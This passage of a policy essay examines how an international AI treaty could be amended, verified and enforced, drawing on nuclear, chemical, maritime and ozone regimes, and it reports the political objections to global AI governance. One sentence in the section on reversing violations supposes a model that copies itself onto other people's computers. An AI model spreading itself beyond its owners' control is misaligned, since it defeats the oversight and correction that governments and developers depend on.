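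Another way to save time is to start without the states that object. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, recommends this for autonomous weapons and takes the ban on cluster munitions as its model. Willing states set a goal and a deadline, invite campaign groups, and vote when they cannot reach consensus. The cluster munitions process began in Oslo in February 2007, and the treaty took effect in August 2010. It has 111 members by the article's count, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined, and Lithuania left in 2025. AMC Insights argues that the standards set by such treaties spread and damage the reputation of states that ignore them. That may be true of a weapon whose victims people can see, but such a treaty would do little about frontier AI, because most of the chips are in two countries that would probably stay out.

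### Amendments that take effect unless states object

Treaties are normally slow to amend, which makes it harder for one that took years to write to keep up with AI. Each state has to accept an amendment, and many need their parliaments to approve it. Amendments to IMO conventions used to need acceptance from two-thirds of a convention's members. The IMO explains that amending a widely joined convention therefore took more acceptances than bringing it into force had. States adopted amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect.

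The 1974 version of SOLAS replaced this rule with "tacit acceptance", which treats silence as consent. The IMO's safety committee adopts an amendment by a two-thirds vote and sends it to the member governments. They are deemed to have accepted it after two years, or after a shorter period of at least one year if the committee chooses. Two kinds of objection can stop it:

- more than one-third of the member governments object; or
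- the governments that object have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage between them.

If neither happens, the amendment takes effect six months later for everyone except the governments that objected. Jahajee's *How does a convention comes into force?*, which reposts the IMO's account, gives the usual total as 18 to 24 months. For example, after the September 2001 attacks, states adopted new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, and these took effect in July 2004. Tacit acceptance covers most of the technical annexes, but changes to the articles of SOLAS need express acceptance by two-thirds of the members.

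The IMO sometimes chooses to update its rules more slowly than it could. It now groups most SOLAS amendments into batches that take effect every four years, so that shipbuilders can plan.

Tacit acceptance has worked well for fire doors and lifeboats, but in October 2025 states fought over using it for the IMO's Net-Zero Framework. The framework would have amended MARPOL, the pollution convention, to limit greenhouse gas emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limits. BIMCO (2025), a shipowners' association, reports that several governments thought an economic measure went beyond MARPOL's scope, although the IMO's lawyers had advised that members could choose to include one. Opponents proposed explicit acceptance, which would have required governments to approve the framework one by one before it took effect. Others insisted on tacit acceptance, the usual procedure.

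Members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn the meeting for a year without deciding on the framework, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*. China and India voted to postpone, while Japan and South Korea abstained after supporting the framework in April (CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*). In 2026 the committee set up a working group to look for a compromise and planned to resume on 4 December (the IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus*). A limit on training compute would cost some countries far more than a new fire door, so an attempt to tighten it would probably meet the same resistance.

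### How Novichok agents got onto the chemical list

Members can change the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention in two ways. A formal amendment fails if any member votes against it at the amendment conference. Changes to the lists of chemicals follow a simplified procedure. The director-general has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the Executive Council has another 90 to make a recommendation. If the council recommends the change and no member objects within 90 days, it is approved and takes effect 180 days after the director-general notifies members. These periods add up to 420 days, or about 14 months. If a member objects, the proposal goes to the full conference of members, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority.

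Members first used this procedure to add chemicals to the lists after the Salisbury poisoning:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attackers poison Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia |
| 12 April 2018 | The OPCW confirms Britain's identification of the nerve agent |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose listing two families of Novichok agents |
| 30 November 2018 | Russia makes a proposal of its own |
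| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the three countries' proposal |
| April 2019 | Russia objects, after the council fails to agree on the Russian proposal |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts both proposals by consensus, with Russia's in revised form |
| 7 June 2020 | The new entries take effect |

The change took almost 20 months from the first proposal and 27 months from the attack. Russia's objection accounts for about eight of those months. The delay did little harm, because the convention's general ban already covered unlisted poisons. An AI treaty built around a compute threshold would have no such general ban, so a dangerous training run below the threshold would be lawful until the members lowered it.

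### What the chemists had said

The convention also provides for a Scientific Advisory Board, which tells the director-general about developments that affect the treaty. Its 25 members come from different countries but serve as individual experts. Before each five-yearly review of the convention, the board reports on changes in science and technology. It also sets up temporary groups on particular subjects, such as the growing overlap between chemistry and biology.

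A former Soviet chemist had publicly described Novichok agents long before the Salisbury attack, but the board reported for the 2013 review that it had too little information to comment on whether they existed. After the attack, the director-general asked the board for advice on new nerve agents, and it replied within about two months. Governments then took nearly two more years to change the list. Better scientific advice would have saved little of that time, although a more suspicious board might have started the process years earlier.

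The UN has a scientific panel on AI, but no AI treaty has a list for the panel to correct. If governments wrote such a list, they could copy the deadlines in the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure and oblige a council to vote on the panel's proposals within, say, 90 days. The panel would also need information from the companies, because outsiders can't learn what an unreleased model does unless its developer lets them test it. Chemists outside a weapons programme, by contrast, can often work out what a molecule does from its structure.

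### Could an AI treaty use these procedures?

Tacit acceptance would suit a compute threshold because the treaty's members would be changing only a number, but it might still be too slow. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls about fivefold in the 18 months a quick SOLAS amendment takes, and about 3.5-fold in the 420 days the chemical weapons procedure takes. Members would have to forecast progress in algorithms to choose a number that will be right when it takes effect.

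Governments could avoid repeated votes by putting a schedule in the treaty. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* calls for compute thresholds and a procedure for lowering them over time. For instance, the limit could fall by two-thirds each year unless members voted to stop it. This goes further than tacit acceptance, since nobody would have to propose the change. But if progress slowed, the limit would keep falling, and it would restrict harmless work until enough governments agreed to act.

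Drafters would also have to decide whose objections count. SOLAS gives weight to tonnage because a safety rule that most of the fleet ignores is of little use. According to i-law's text of the convention, its entry into force likewise required 25 states with at least half of the world's tonnage. The obvious equivalent for AI is a share of the world's computing power, but on Gomes's figures, the United States has enough of it to block any amendment alone. If objections were counted only by state, about 60 small countries could block a change that both the United States and China wanted. A rule that blocked an amendment only if both countries objected would be harder to abuse, though neither would like to lose its veto.

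### A framework first and protocols later

Governments could also agree on a general treaty (a framework convention) now and leave the difficult details until later. The convention sets objectives, commits members to them in broad terms, and creates a regular conference and a secretariat through which members negotiate detailed agreements, called protocols. The best-known example is the UN climate convention of 1992, under which states later negotiated the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement.

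Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, examine whether a framework convention would work for AI. They mainly fear that the world will otherwise split into two regimes. The United States and its allies might write mild safety rules that preserve their lead, while China gathers the excluded countries around a treaty that emphasises sharing the benefits. A framework could cover both safety and benefit-sharing in terms vague enough for each side to accept. It would also avoid fixing detailed rules before anyone understands the technology, which matters because multilateral treaties are hard to amend.

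The record of framework conventions is discouraging, as Villalobos and Maas show with these examples:

| Convention | Protocol or later agreement | Years between the two taking effect |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol, on modified organisms | 10 |
| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol, on genetic resources | 21 |
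| Ozone layer | Montreal Protocol | Less than 1 |

The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück points out that states usually choose a framework treaty because they are deadlocked, so the protocols that follow are hard to negotiate too. Some governments also treat the treaty's vague minimum requirements as all they have to do.

The ozone case is the most hopeful because states acted quickly. They signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two and a half years later, in September 1987. Conditions were unusually good. Scientists announced the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, few companies made ozone-depleting chemicals, and the largest of those companies came to support controls as substitutes became possible. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no substitute to sell.

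Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid. The convention would contain firm obligations and verification from the start where states already agree, and leave the rest to protocols. To prevent a long wait for those protocols, it would list the ones members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. It could also reserve some AI benefits or market access for countries that comply. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues had already proposed a convention with a protocol on global safety and security risks.

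The hybrid is better than a purely general treaty, but it depends on how much governments agree on. Villalobos and Maas's evidence for such agreement is largely two UN resolutions calling for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which require little of anyone. One of their suggested red lines would cover highly advanced systems capable of long-range planning. Companies now compete to build agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so even this supposed point of agreement would be contested. The framework convention on AI that the Council of Europe adopted in 2024 makes exceptions for national security and defence.

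### Arms control before the weapon exists

Because regulation takes so long, some arms control specialists want it to start earlier. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations, and that decisions about releasing a model directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. Arms Control Today (2026) introduces the argument as a call for governments, companies and security experts to shape the technology together before their choices become constraints.

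The same three specialists helped write a statement of principles after a conference of more than 100 experts in California in April 2026. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, ask developers to assess new capabilities before release, consider whether these make weapons easier to acquire, and support stronger oversight as risks increase. They add that restrictions on access to dangerous capabilities should come with efforts to reduce the reasons for wanting them. The principles put the duty on developers, who learn of a danger first. Compliance is voluntary, however, and a company in a close race has a strong reason to interpret "stronger oversight" leniently.

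Governments have tried before to ban weapons in advance. In 1899 they agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons or similar craft, when nobody could do it accurately. France, Germany and Russia stayed out when the ban came up for renewal in 1907, and all three bombed from the air in the First World War. A 1995 protocol against lasers designed to blind soldiers has held up much better, probably because armies had other ways to disable an enemy.

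AI looks more like the aircraft. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) observe in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that states invest so heavily in AI because it could greatly amplify their power. Anticipatory arms control therefore has its best chance with narrow capabilities that no major power badly needs, such as helping amateurs make a pathogen, and a much worse chance with general capability, from which every government expects to gain.

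Company leaders' own warnings may make early action easier to defend. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026), the former State Department legal adviser Harold Koh and Beatrice Walton argue that their profession should respond to these warnings with urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Villalobos and Maas point to existing customary law that lawyers could build on, including the principle that a state should not let activities on its territory harm other states. A government could invoke that principle after an incident without waiting for a treaty, although it would be hard to say in advance how much testing the principle requires.

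### Consenting to rules that nobody has written yet

A parliament that ratifies a treaty approves the text in front of it, but fast amendment through tacit acceptance can later bind the country to rules that its parliament never saw. The Reagan administration objected to the seabed terms in UNCLOS partly because of this problem, and the same objection came up again over the Net-Zero Framework.

This danger exists even when members change only a number. A training limit of 10^24 FLOP mainly concerns companies and large laboratories, but lowering it to 10^22 would also cover many universities. A government could sign a treaty about a few giant companies and ten years later have to license its own researchers.

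Defenders of tacit acceptance reply that governments keep a choice. Governments know that amendments will come, take part in the votes, and under SOLAS can exempt themselves from an amendment by objecting to it. They can also leave after five years of membership, with a year's notice. Abashidze (2025), in *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions*, treats binding rules as crucial to order at sea. Most governments evidently agree, since they have accepted this procedure for half a century.

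In practice, a country that leaves SOLAS does not free its ships from the treaty's standards, because foreign ports apply them anyway. An AI treaty that controlled chip sales would put similar pressure on any state considering leaving. The right to object to individual rules would do more damage in an AI treaty than in SOLAS. One small country that opts out of a rule on lifeboats does little harm to the others, but if the United States or China opted out of a lower training limit, few other countries would see much point in keeping to it.

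The Montreal Protocol offers a better model. A two-thirds vote of its members, including majorities of both developed and developing countries, can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The new limits bind all members six months after notification, and none can opt out. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each state must ratify. The US Senate approved the protocol, so it has accepted binding changes in advance when it knew how far they could go. An AI treaty could likewise let its members vote to lower the compute threshold to a stated minimum, and require ratification for anything below that or for any new kind of control. The minimum would have to be low enough to last for some years, which would make it harder to get the treaty signed.

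## Violations, withdrawal and enforcement

A compute limit that binds every member still needs some consequence for a member that exceeds it. The organisations that run the older regimes can establish that a state has broken the rules, but they have only mild penalties of their own. Only the UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto them. These are also the five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons.

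| Regime | Who makes the finding | Penalties | What can block them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | The IAEA's 35-member board, by majority vote | The board can cut off technical aid, and the Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force | A veto in the Council |
| Chemical | OPCW investigators report, and the members decide, by two-thirds if they cannot agree | Members can suspend a state's voting rights and recommend joint measures, and the Council can go further | A veto, for anything the Council does |
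| Law of the sea | A court or tribunal | None, although the ruling is legally binding | The losing state's refusal |

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. Within a few months, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), inspectors found that the plutonium North Korea had declared did not match the waste from producing it, which suggested that it had made more. After North Korea refused a special inspection, the IAEA's board found it non-compliant on 1 April 1993 and reported it to the Security Council. The Council called on it to comply but imposed no penalty.

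In May 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer work out how much plutonium the fuel had produced. The IAEA's board suspended all non-medical technical aid, and North Korea left the agency three days later. The United States then negotiated a deal outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for two power reactors and deliveries of fuel oil, and IAEA inspectors stayed at the Nyongbyon site to monitor the freeze.

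The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme. The oil deliveries stopped, and North Korea cut the agency's seals and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed to need only one day, because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. The board reported North Korea to the Council again in February. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb on 9 October 2006, more than thirteen years after the first finding.

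North Korea has tested five more bombs since. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions (Newsday, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, 2026).

### Iran

The IAEA's board first reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and sanctions followed that December. Under a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted more inspections in return for sanctions relief. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) explains the deal's way around the veto, known as snapback. If any participant reported a serious breach, the Council had to vote within 30 days on whether to continue the relief. The old sanctions returned unless that vote passed, so a veto could not block them.

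President Trump took the United States out of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%. On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States later joined the attack. Neither the board nor the UN Security Council had authorised it, and Israel is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

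The four Western governments behind the resolution had delayed a report to the UN Security Council to give Iran time to change course, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The IAEA board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions (The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*).

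Snapback was quicker. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to continue the relief, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China consider this illegal. The experts who should have monitored the sanctions never took up their posts, and on 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. The mechanism formally restored the sanctions but could not make Russia and China, two of Iran's large trading partners, apply them.

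In November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites in Iran. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the only place they had inspected since the June 2025 war was the Bushehr power plant, most recently in September. Before the war, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, containing about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten of the IAEA's significant quantities. Inspectors should check such material every month, but they have not seen it for a year and a half. They also do not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they were due to visit on the day the bombing began.

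Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the United States threatens further attacks. The two countries have been at war since 28 February 2026, and Iranian officials complain that their enemies bombed inspected plants and then blamed Iran for the lack of inspections. The complaint has some merit, although the IAEA's director general says that a state cannot suspend its safeguards under any circumstances. On 23 November the head of the Iranian parliament's security committee said it was ready to pass a law on leaving the NPT as soon as the country's leaders decided to (Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026)).

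Murphy (2026) notes in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. This set the programme back, but it also left inspectors not knowing where the most dangerous material was. A government considering whether to declare its data centres to an AI inspectorate may conclude that an attacker could use the list of declared sites to choose targets.

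### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed at least 1,200 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The United States threatened to strike and then agreed with Russia on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) that autumn and declared more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy by January 2016.

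Syria's government kept using chemical weapons, mostly chlorine, after agreeing to give them up. The Security Council had said in 2013 that it would impose measures if Syria broke the agreement, but Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. That November Russia also ended the UN-backed investigation into who was responsible for the attacks. No country has a veto in the OPCW, so its members were able to vote in June 2018 to let the organisation identify the attackers itself. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force, and in April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Syria lost little by this, and inspectors got much fuller access only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024.

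Costanzi nonetheless counts Syria as evidence that the convention works. By one think tank's count, 38 chemical attacks killed 1,444 people before Syria joined, and 311 attacks killed 517 afterwards. The fall in deaths depends almost entirely on the Ghouta attack. Without it, chemical attacks killed at most 244 people before Syria joined, fewer than afterwards, though over a much shorter period. Costanzi's explanation is still plausible, because a government that had given up hundreds of tonnes of nerve-agent ingredients would have found it harder to carry out another attack on that scale.

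### The South China Sea

UNCLOS has compulsory dispute settlement, which is unusual for a treaty of its size. In January 2013 the Philippines used it to challenge China's claims in the South China Sea. China refused to take part, but the case went ahead. On 12 July 2016 the five arbitrators ruled unanimously that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of that sea. They also found that China had violated Philippine rights by interfering with fishing and by building an artificial island on Mischief Reef.

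China called the award "null and void" and kept its bases. Its coast guard still uses water cannon against Philippine boats. The convention provides no penalty for this, and China could veto any attempt in the Security Council to impose one. The United States used its veto in 1986 to block a call for it to obey the International Court of Justice in a case brought by Nicaragua.

A ruling can have some effect even when a state rejects it. Russia boycotted a case over its 2013 seizure of the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise* and lost, but in 2019 it agreed to pay the Netherlands €2.7 million, about half of what the arbitrators had awarded. The sum was small and the ship was already free, whereas China would have had to give up a military position it considers important.

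### What Wasil concludes from such cases

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* on the legal website Lawfare, studied Iran, Syria and Russia to see what an AI agency could expect. The IAEA cannot punish violators, so enforcement depends on what individual governments want, especially the most powerful ones. Wasil's example is the end of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which a change of US president was enough to undermine. The United States accused Russia in 2024 of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, but no official OPCW investigation followed.

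The article goes too far in claiming that the OPCW can remove a member. Under the CWC, a state may not be deprived of its membership. Members can refuse to elect a state to the Executive Council, as they did with Russia in November 2023, but the state then loses only influence.

Wasil still favours verification, because governments argue more productively when they trust the same facts. The article also sets a modest goal for an AI agreement, which is to delay advanced AI for perhaps 10 to 50 years while a joint laboratory learns how to build it safely. The agreement should not try to prevent advanced AI permanently, because compliance rises and falls with politics. An agreement intended only to delay advanced AI could succeed even if it eventually broke down.

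Brundage observes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, but Iran was bombed anyway. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and such a decision is much harder to verify than enrichment. Inspectors of AI companies would have the same difficulty. They could keep track of the ten largest data centres, but they might not notice that a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up its work.

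### How much did the treaties prevent?

Few treaties have achieved as much as those on nuclear and chemical weapons. In March 1963 President Kennedy said that there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, counts nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. The CWC's members have destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that they declared.

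It is much harder to say how far the treaties caused them. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban when he made his prediction, so he had a reason to choose an alarming number. Marginal Revolution's *How effective was the IAEA?* (2023) quotes an official history of the agency, which calls it "essentially irrelevant to the nuclear arms race" for nearly forty years, and concludes that international regulation of AI would need strong American backing. The quotation proves less than it seems to, because the agency had no mandate to limit the superpowers' arsenals. But the United States clearly did much of the enforcing. It put pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for their defence. South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French plutonium plant in the 1970s after the United States threatened to reduce its support, and Taiwan shut down a research reactor in 1988.

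The treaties also contributed to these cases. When a government has promised not to build a bomb and has let inspectors in, its allies can hold it to a definite commitment. But deterrence probably explains better than the NPT why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945.

Chemical weapons were easier to give up because they are of little use to modern armies. Soldiers with masks and suits can survive a gas attack, and the wind can carry the gas back to the side that released it. The Syrian government used its chemical weapons mainly against people without masks, and the convention failed to stop it. The convention probably mattered more in getting stockpiles destroyed, which was slow and expensive. The United States finished sixteen years after its original deadline, and Congress might have stopped funding the work without an international obligation.

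Alliances could also help enforce an AI treaty. Britain, Japan and South Korea would find it hard to defy the United States on AI while relying on it for defence, but the United States and China do not rely on another country in this way.

### How much warning would a violation give?

The 2015 deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that governments would have time to respond. Brundage warns that the equivalent period for AI could be hours, minutes or seconds for some kinds of change, though the most dangerous projects might take months.

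For training runs, the period can be calculated. Suppose a government expels the inspectors from a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, the chips perform about 4 × 10^19 operations a second:

10^24 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^19 FLOP per second) = 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours

The government would pass the limit in MIRI's draft on the same day and reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. If the other members took as long as the IAEA's board took to report Iran, the site could perform about 1.6 × 10^27 operations in that time, more than any limit in the proposals described earlier.

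Withdrawal is a problem for the same reason. If an AI treaty copied the NPT's three-month notice period, a state could import chips while complying, give notice, and finish a very large training run within weeks of leaving. Drafters could require longer notice, or make chip sales conditional on the buyer returning the chips if it withdraws. But a government that had decided to leave might well keep the chips, as North Korea kept its plutonium.

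A violation found late would also be harder to reverse. Inspectors could watch Syria's chemicals burn and count South Africa's uranium, but they couldn't confirm that a government had deleted every copy of a model. Confiscating hardware would still work for the largest models, which are of little use without thousands of chips, but it would fail for a model small enough to run on a few machines. If a model could copy itself to other people's computers, even the government that trained it might be unable to undo the violation.

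### Penalties in the AI proposals

Most proposals rely on chips for enforcement. Belfield would bar uncertified states from importing them, and would also let governments halt unauthorised training runs and sanction the laboratories and data centres responsible. Trager and colleagues want trade restrictions to apply by default, which resembles snapback. A treaty could combine these ideas by stopping chip sales to a country 30 days after inspectors report that it has refused them access, unless the other members vote to continue sales. This might work better than the sanctions on Iran, because few companies make advanced chips, while dozens of countries can buy Iranian oil.

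The two leading powers would be much harder to punish. The United States already has most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan could in theory stop supplying it, and so could the Netherlands, where one company makes the machines for the most advanced chips. But both depend on American protection, and Taiwan in particular could hardly risk losing it. China has its own chip industry, so it is less exposed to a cut-off than most countries.

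The United States and China can still hurt each other without going through the Security Council. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic and military products need, and the United States eased some of its measures as part of a truce. If one side broke an AI treaty by resuming training, the most natural penalty would be for the other to resume too, much as the United States responded to a banned Russian missile by leaving the INF Treaty in 2019. That threat could restrain both countries as long as each believed it could catch up after discovering a violation. If a lead of a few months might be permanent, retaliation would come too late.

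### Mutual threats

A companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that governments would comply with a ban on superintelligence mainly out of fear. On this view, whoever builds superintelligence dies along with everyone else, so a government that understood this would have no reason to cheat. North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has not used them, because it would not survive the response. Some leaders might still see AI as a gamble with a 95% chance of wealth and power. The major powers would have to make clear to those leaders that they would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own lives and would use force if necessary. The page cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent.

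The argument follows from its premise, and enforcement would be a much smaller problem if the leaders of the United States and China both accepted that premise. At present they don't. The US government treats AI as a race worth winning, and most of the companies in the race expect to survive if they succeed.

Iran is also a poor precedent for the countries that matter most, because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China's first test in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered an attack in 1969, but neither went ahead. An American attack on Chinese data centres, or a Chinese attack on American ones, would carry a far greater risk of nuclear war. Sabotage by hackers, which Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise, would be less dangerous, but the targeted government could guard against it and might not know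 who was responsible.

A government that threatens to bomb forbidden projects also needs enough information to find them and to avoid bombing permitted ones. In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed, shortly after the IAEA had reported finding no evidence that the nuclear programme had resumed. Governments that relied on mutual threats would therefore need most of the inspections that a treaty provides, and their rivals would have to believe the results.

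### If one breach is enough

Imperfect enforcement had real value even in North Korea, the nonproliferation regime's worst failure. The freeze from 1994 to 2002 covered a working 5-megawatt reactor and two unfinished ones of 50 and 200 megawatts. North Korea never completed the larger two, which could have produced far more plutonium. It still built nuclear weapons, but its arsenal is much smaller than it might have been.

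Damage from a failed AI treaty might not be limited in this way. Suppose that ten governments or companies each try once to build a forbidden system, and that each has a 5% chance of succeeding undetected. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

With the same odds, ten nuclear programmes would produce on average half a new nuclear power, and the world has survived the arrival of a new nuclear power several times. But if a single superintelligence could kill everyone or give its owner permanent control, a 40% chance of one would be a disastrous result for a treaty. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people who accept this premise want such low limits and such intrusive inspections.

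A treaty that is sometimes broken can still reduce the risk. Without one, all ten developers would proceed openly and many more might join them, so on the same premise the chance of disaster would be much higher than 40%. The treaty would make things worse only if it held back the careful developers while the one that cheated carried on. Something like this happened with biological weapons, which the United States had given up before the 1972 ban that the Soviet Union secretly broke.

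A country that cheated on an AI agreement would start from further behind, at least for some years, because a ban on new training would leave other countries with the strong models they already have. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would need about a hundred years to match that, and GPT-4 is now far behind the frontier. A violator who wanted to overtake everyone would need a very large cluster, which satellites and electricity records have a good chance of revealing. But if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, in five years the small cluster could train a model equal to GPT-4 in about five months.

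## The charge of world government and the reply that it is conspiratorial

Inspectors would need wide powers under a treaty to find a small hidden computing cluster. Opponents of such a treaty say that these powers would lead to world government, meaning a single authority able to make and enforce law over all states without their consent. Some of their critics call this argument a conspiracy theory. The charge matters politically whatever its merits, because the president of the United States has made a version of it, and a limit on frontier AI would achieve little without American support.

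### The American objection

On 22 September 2026 Guterres called for more oversight of AI in a speech to the UN General Assembly. Less than an hour later, as Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, President Trump told the delegates that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He did not name a treaty or agency in that sentence.

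Trump went on to say that the people warning about AI were "the very same people" who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years, according to Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*. He argued that whoever masters the technology first wins, though he added that "we have to be careful". Earlier that month he had called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and said the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president, as Roytburg notes. The comparison with climate campaigners is a poor fit, because two of the people then asking for international standards, Altman and Amodei, run companies that an AI agency would regulate.

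Trump's officials have given more conventional reasons. At the Security Council in September 2025, Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He also called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said that AI could not bring a brighter future "if it is subject to bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, offered "innovation sovereignty" as the alternative, meaning a country's ability to contribute to future breakthroughs (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* approves of the policy and sums it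 up as a refusal to let the UN dictate American rules.

These arguments are about efficiency and sovereignty, and they don't depend on anyone scheming. The administration objects to a central body with authority over American AI, which is a narrower objection than "globalist scheme" suggests, and it is open to some other international arrangements. In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system. By November 2026 the administration also had a dialogue with China on AI (IANS, *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, 2026).

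### Thiel's one-world state

Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and of the data analysis company Palantir, has made the most elaborate version of the charge. He presented it in four private lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, then took them to Paris, Rome and Nashville. The lectures are about the Antichrist, the figure in Christian prophecy who deceives and rules the world before its end.

Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), a fairly sympathetic account in a libertarian magazine, reports Thiel's view that the Antichrist of this century will be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". In Thiel's account, he will talk constantly about the end of the world and promise "peace and safety", a phrase from the New Testament. Frightened people will accept a state with supreme power, and he will use it to rule the world. Thiel names the AI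 researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science".

Thiel had drawn the same contrast at Oxford in 2023, when he said that "perhaps we should fear the one-world totalitarian state more than Armageddon" (The New Republic, *What’s Up With Peter Thiel’s Obsession With the Antichrist?*). Tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions already make it hard for people to hide money from governments, and he counts them as parts of an "Antichrist-like system". He considers the United States the most likely centre of both a one-world state and resistance to it.

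In July 2026 Thiel and Sam Wolfe published a second essay on the subject in the religious journal *First Things*. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the legionnaires in this account are unwitting. In this account, they sincerely want to prevent disasters, but the treaties, shared regulations and AI moratoriums they ask for are what a future world ruler would need. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that Thiel said in Nashville that autumn that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many AI safety researchers have links to it.

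Part of this charge is a reasonable point about institutions that doesn't depend on theology. A government can build something for a good purpose and then lose control of it to a successor who misuses it. The people who set up an AI inspectorate could not guarantee who would run it thirty years later.

### Who calls it a conspiracy theory?

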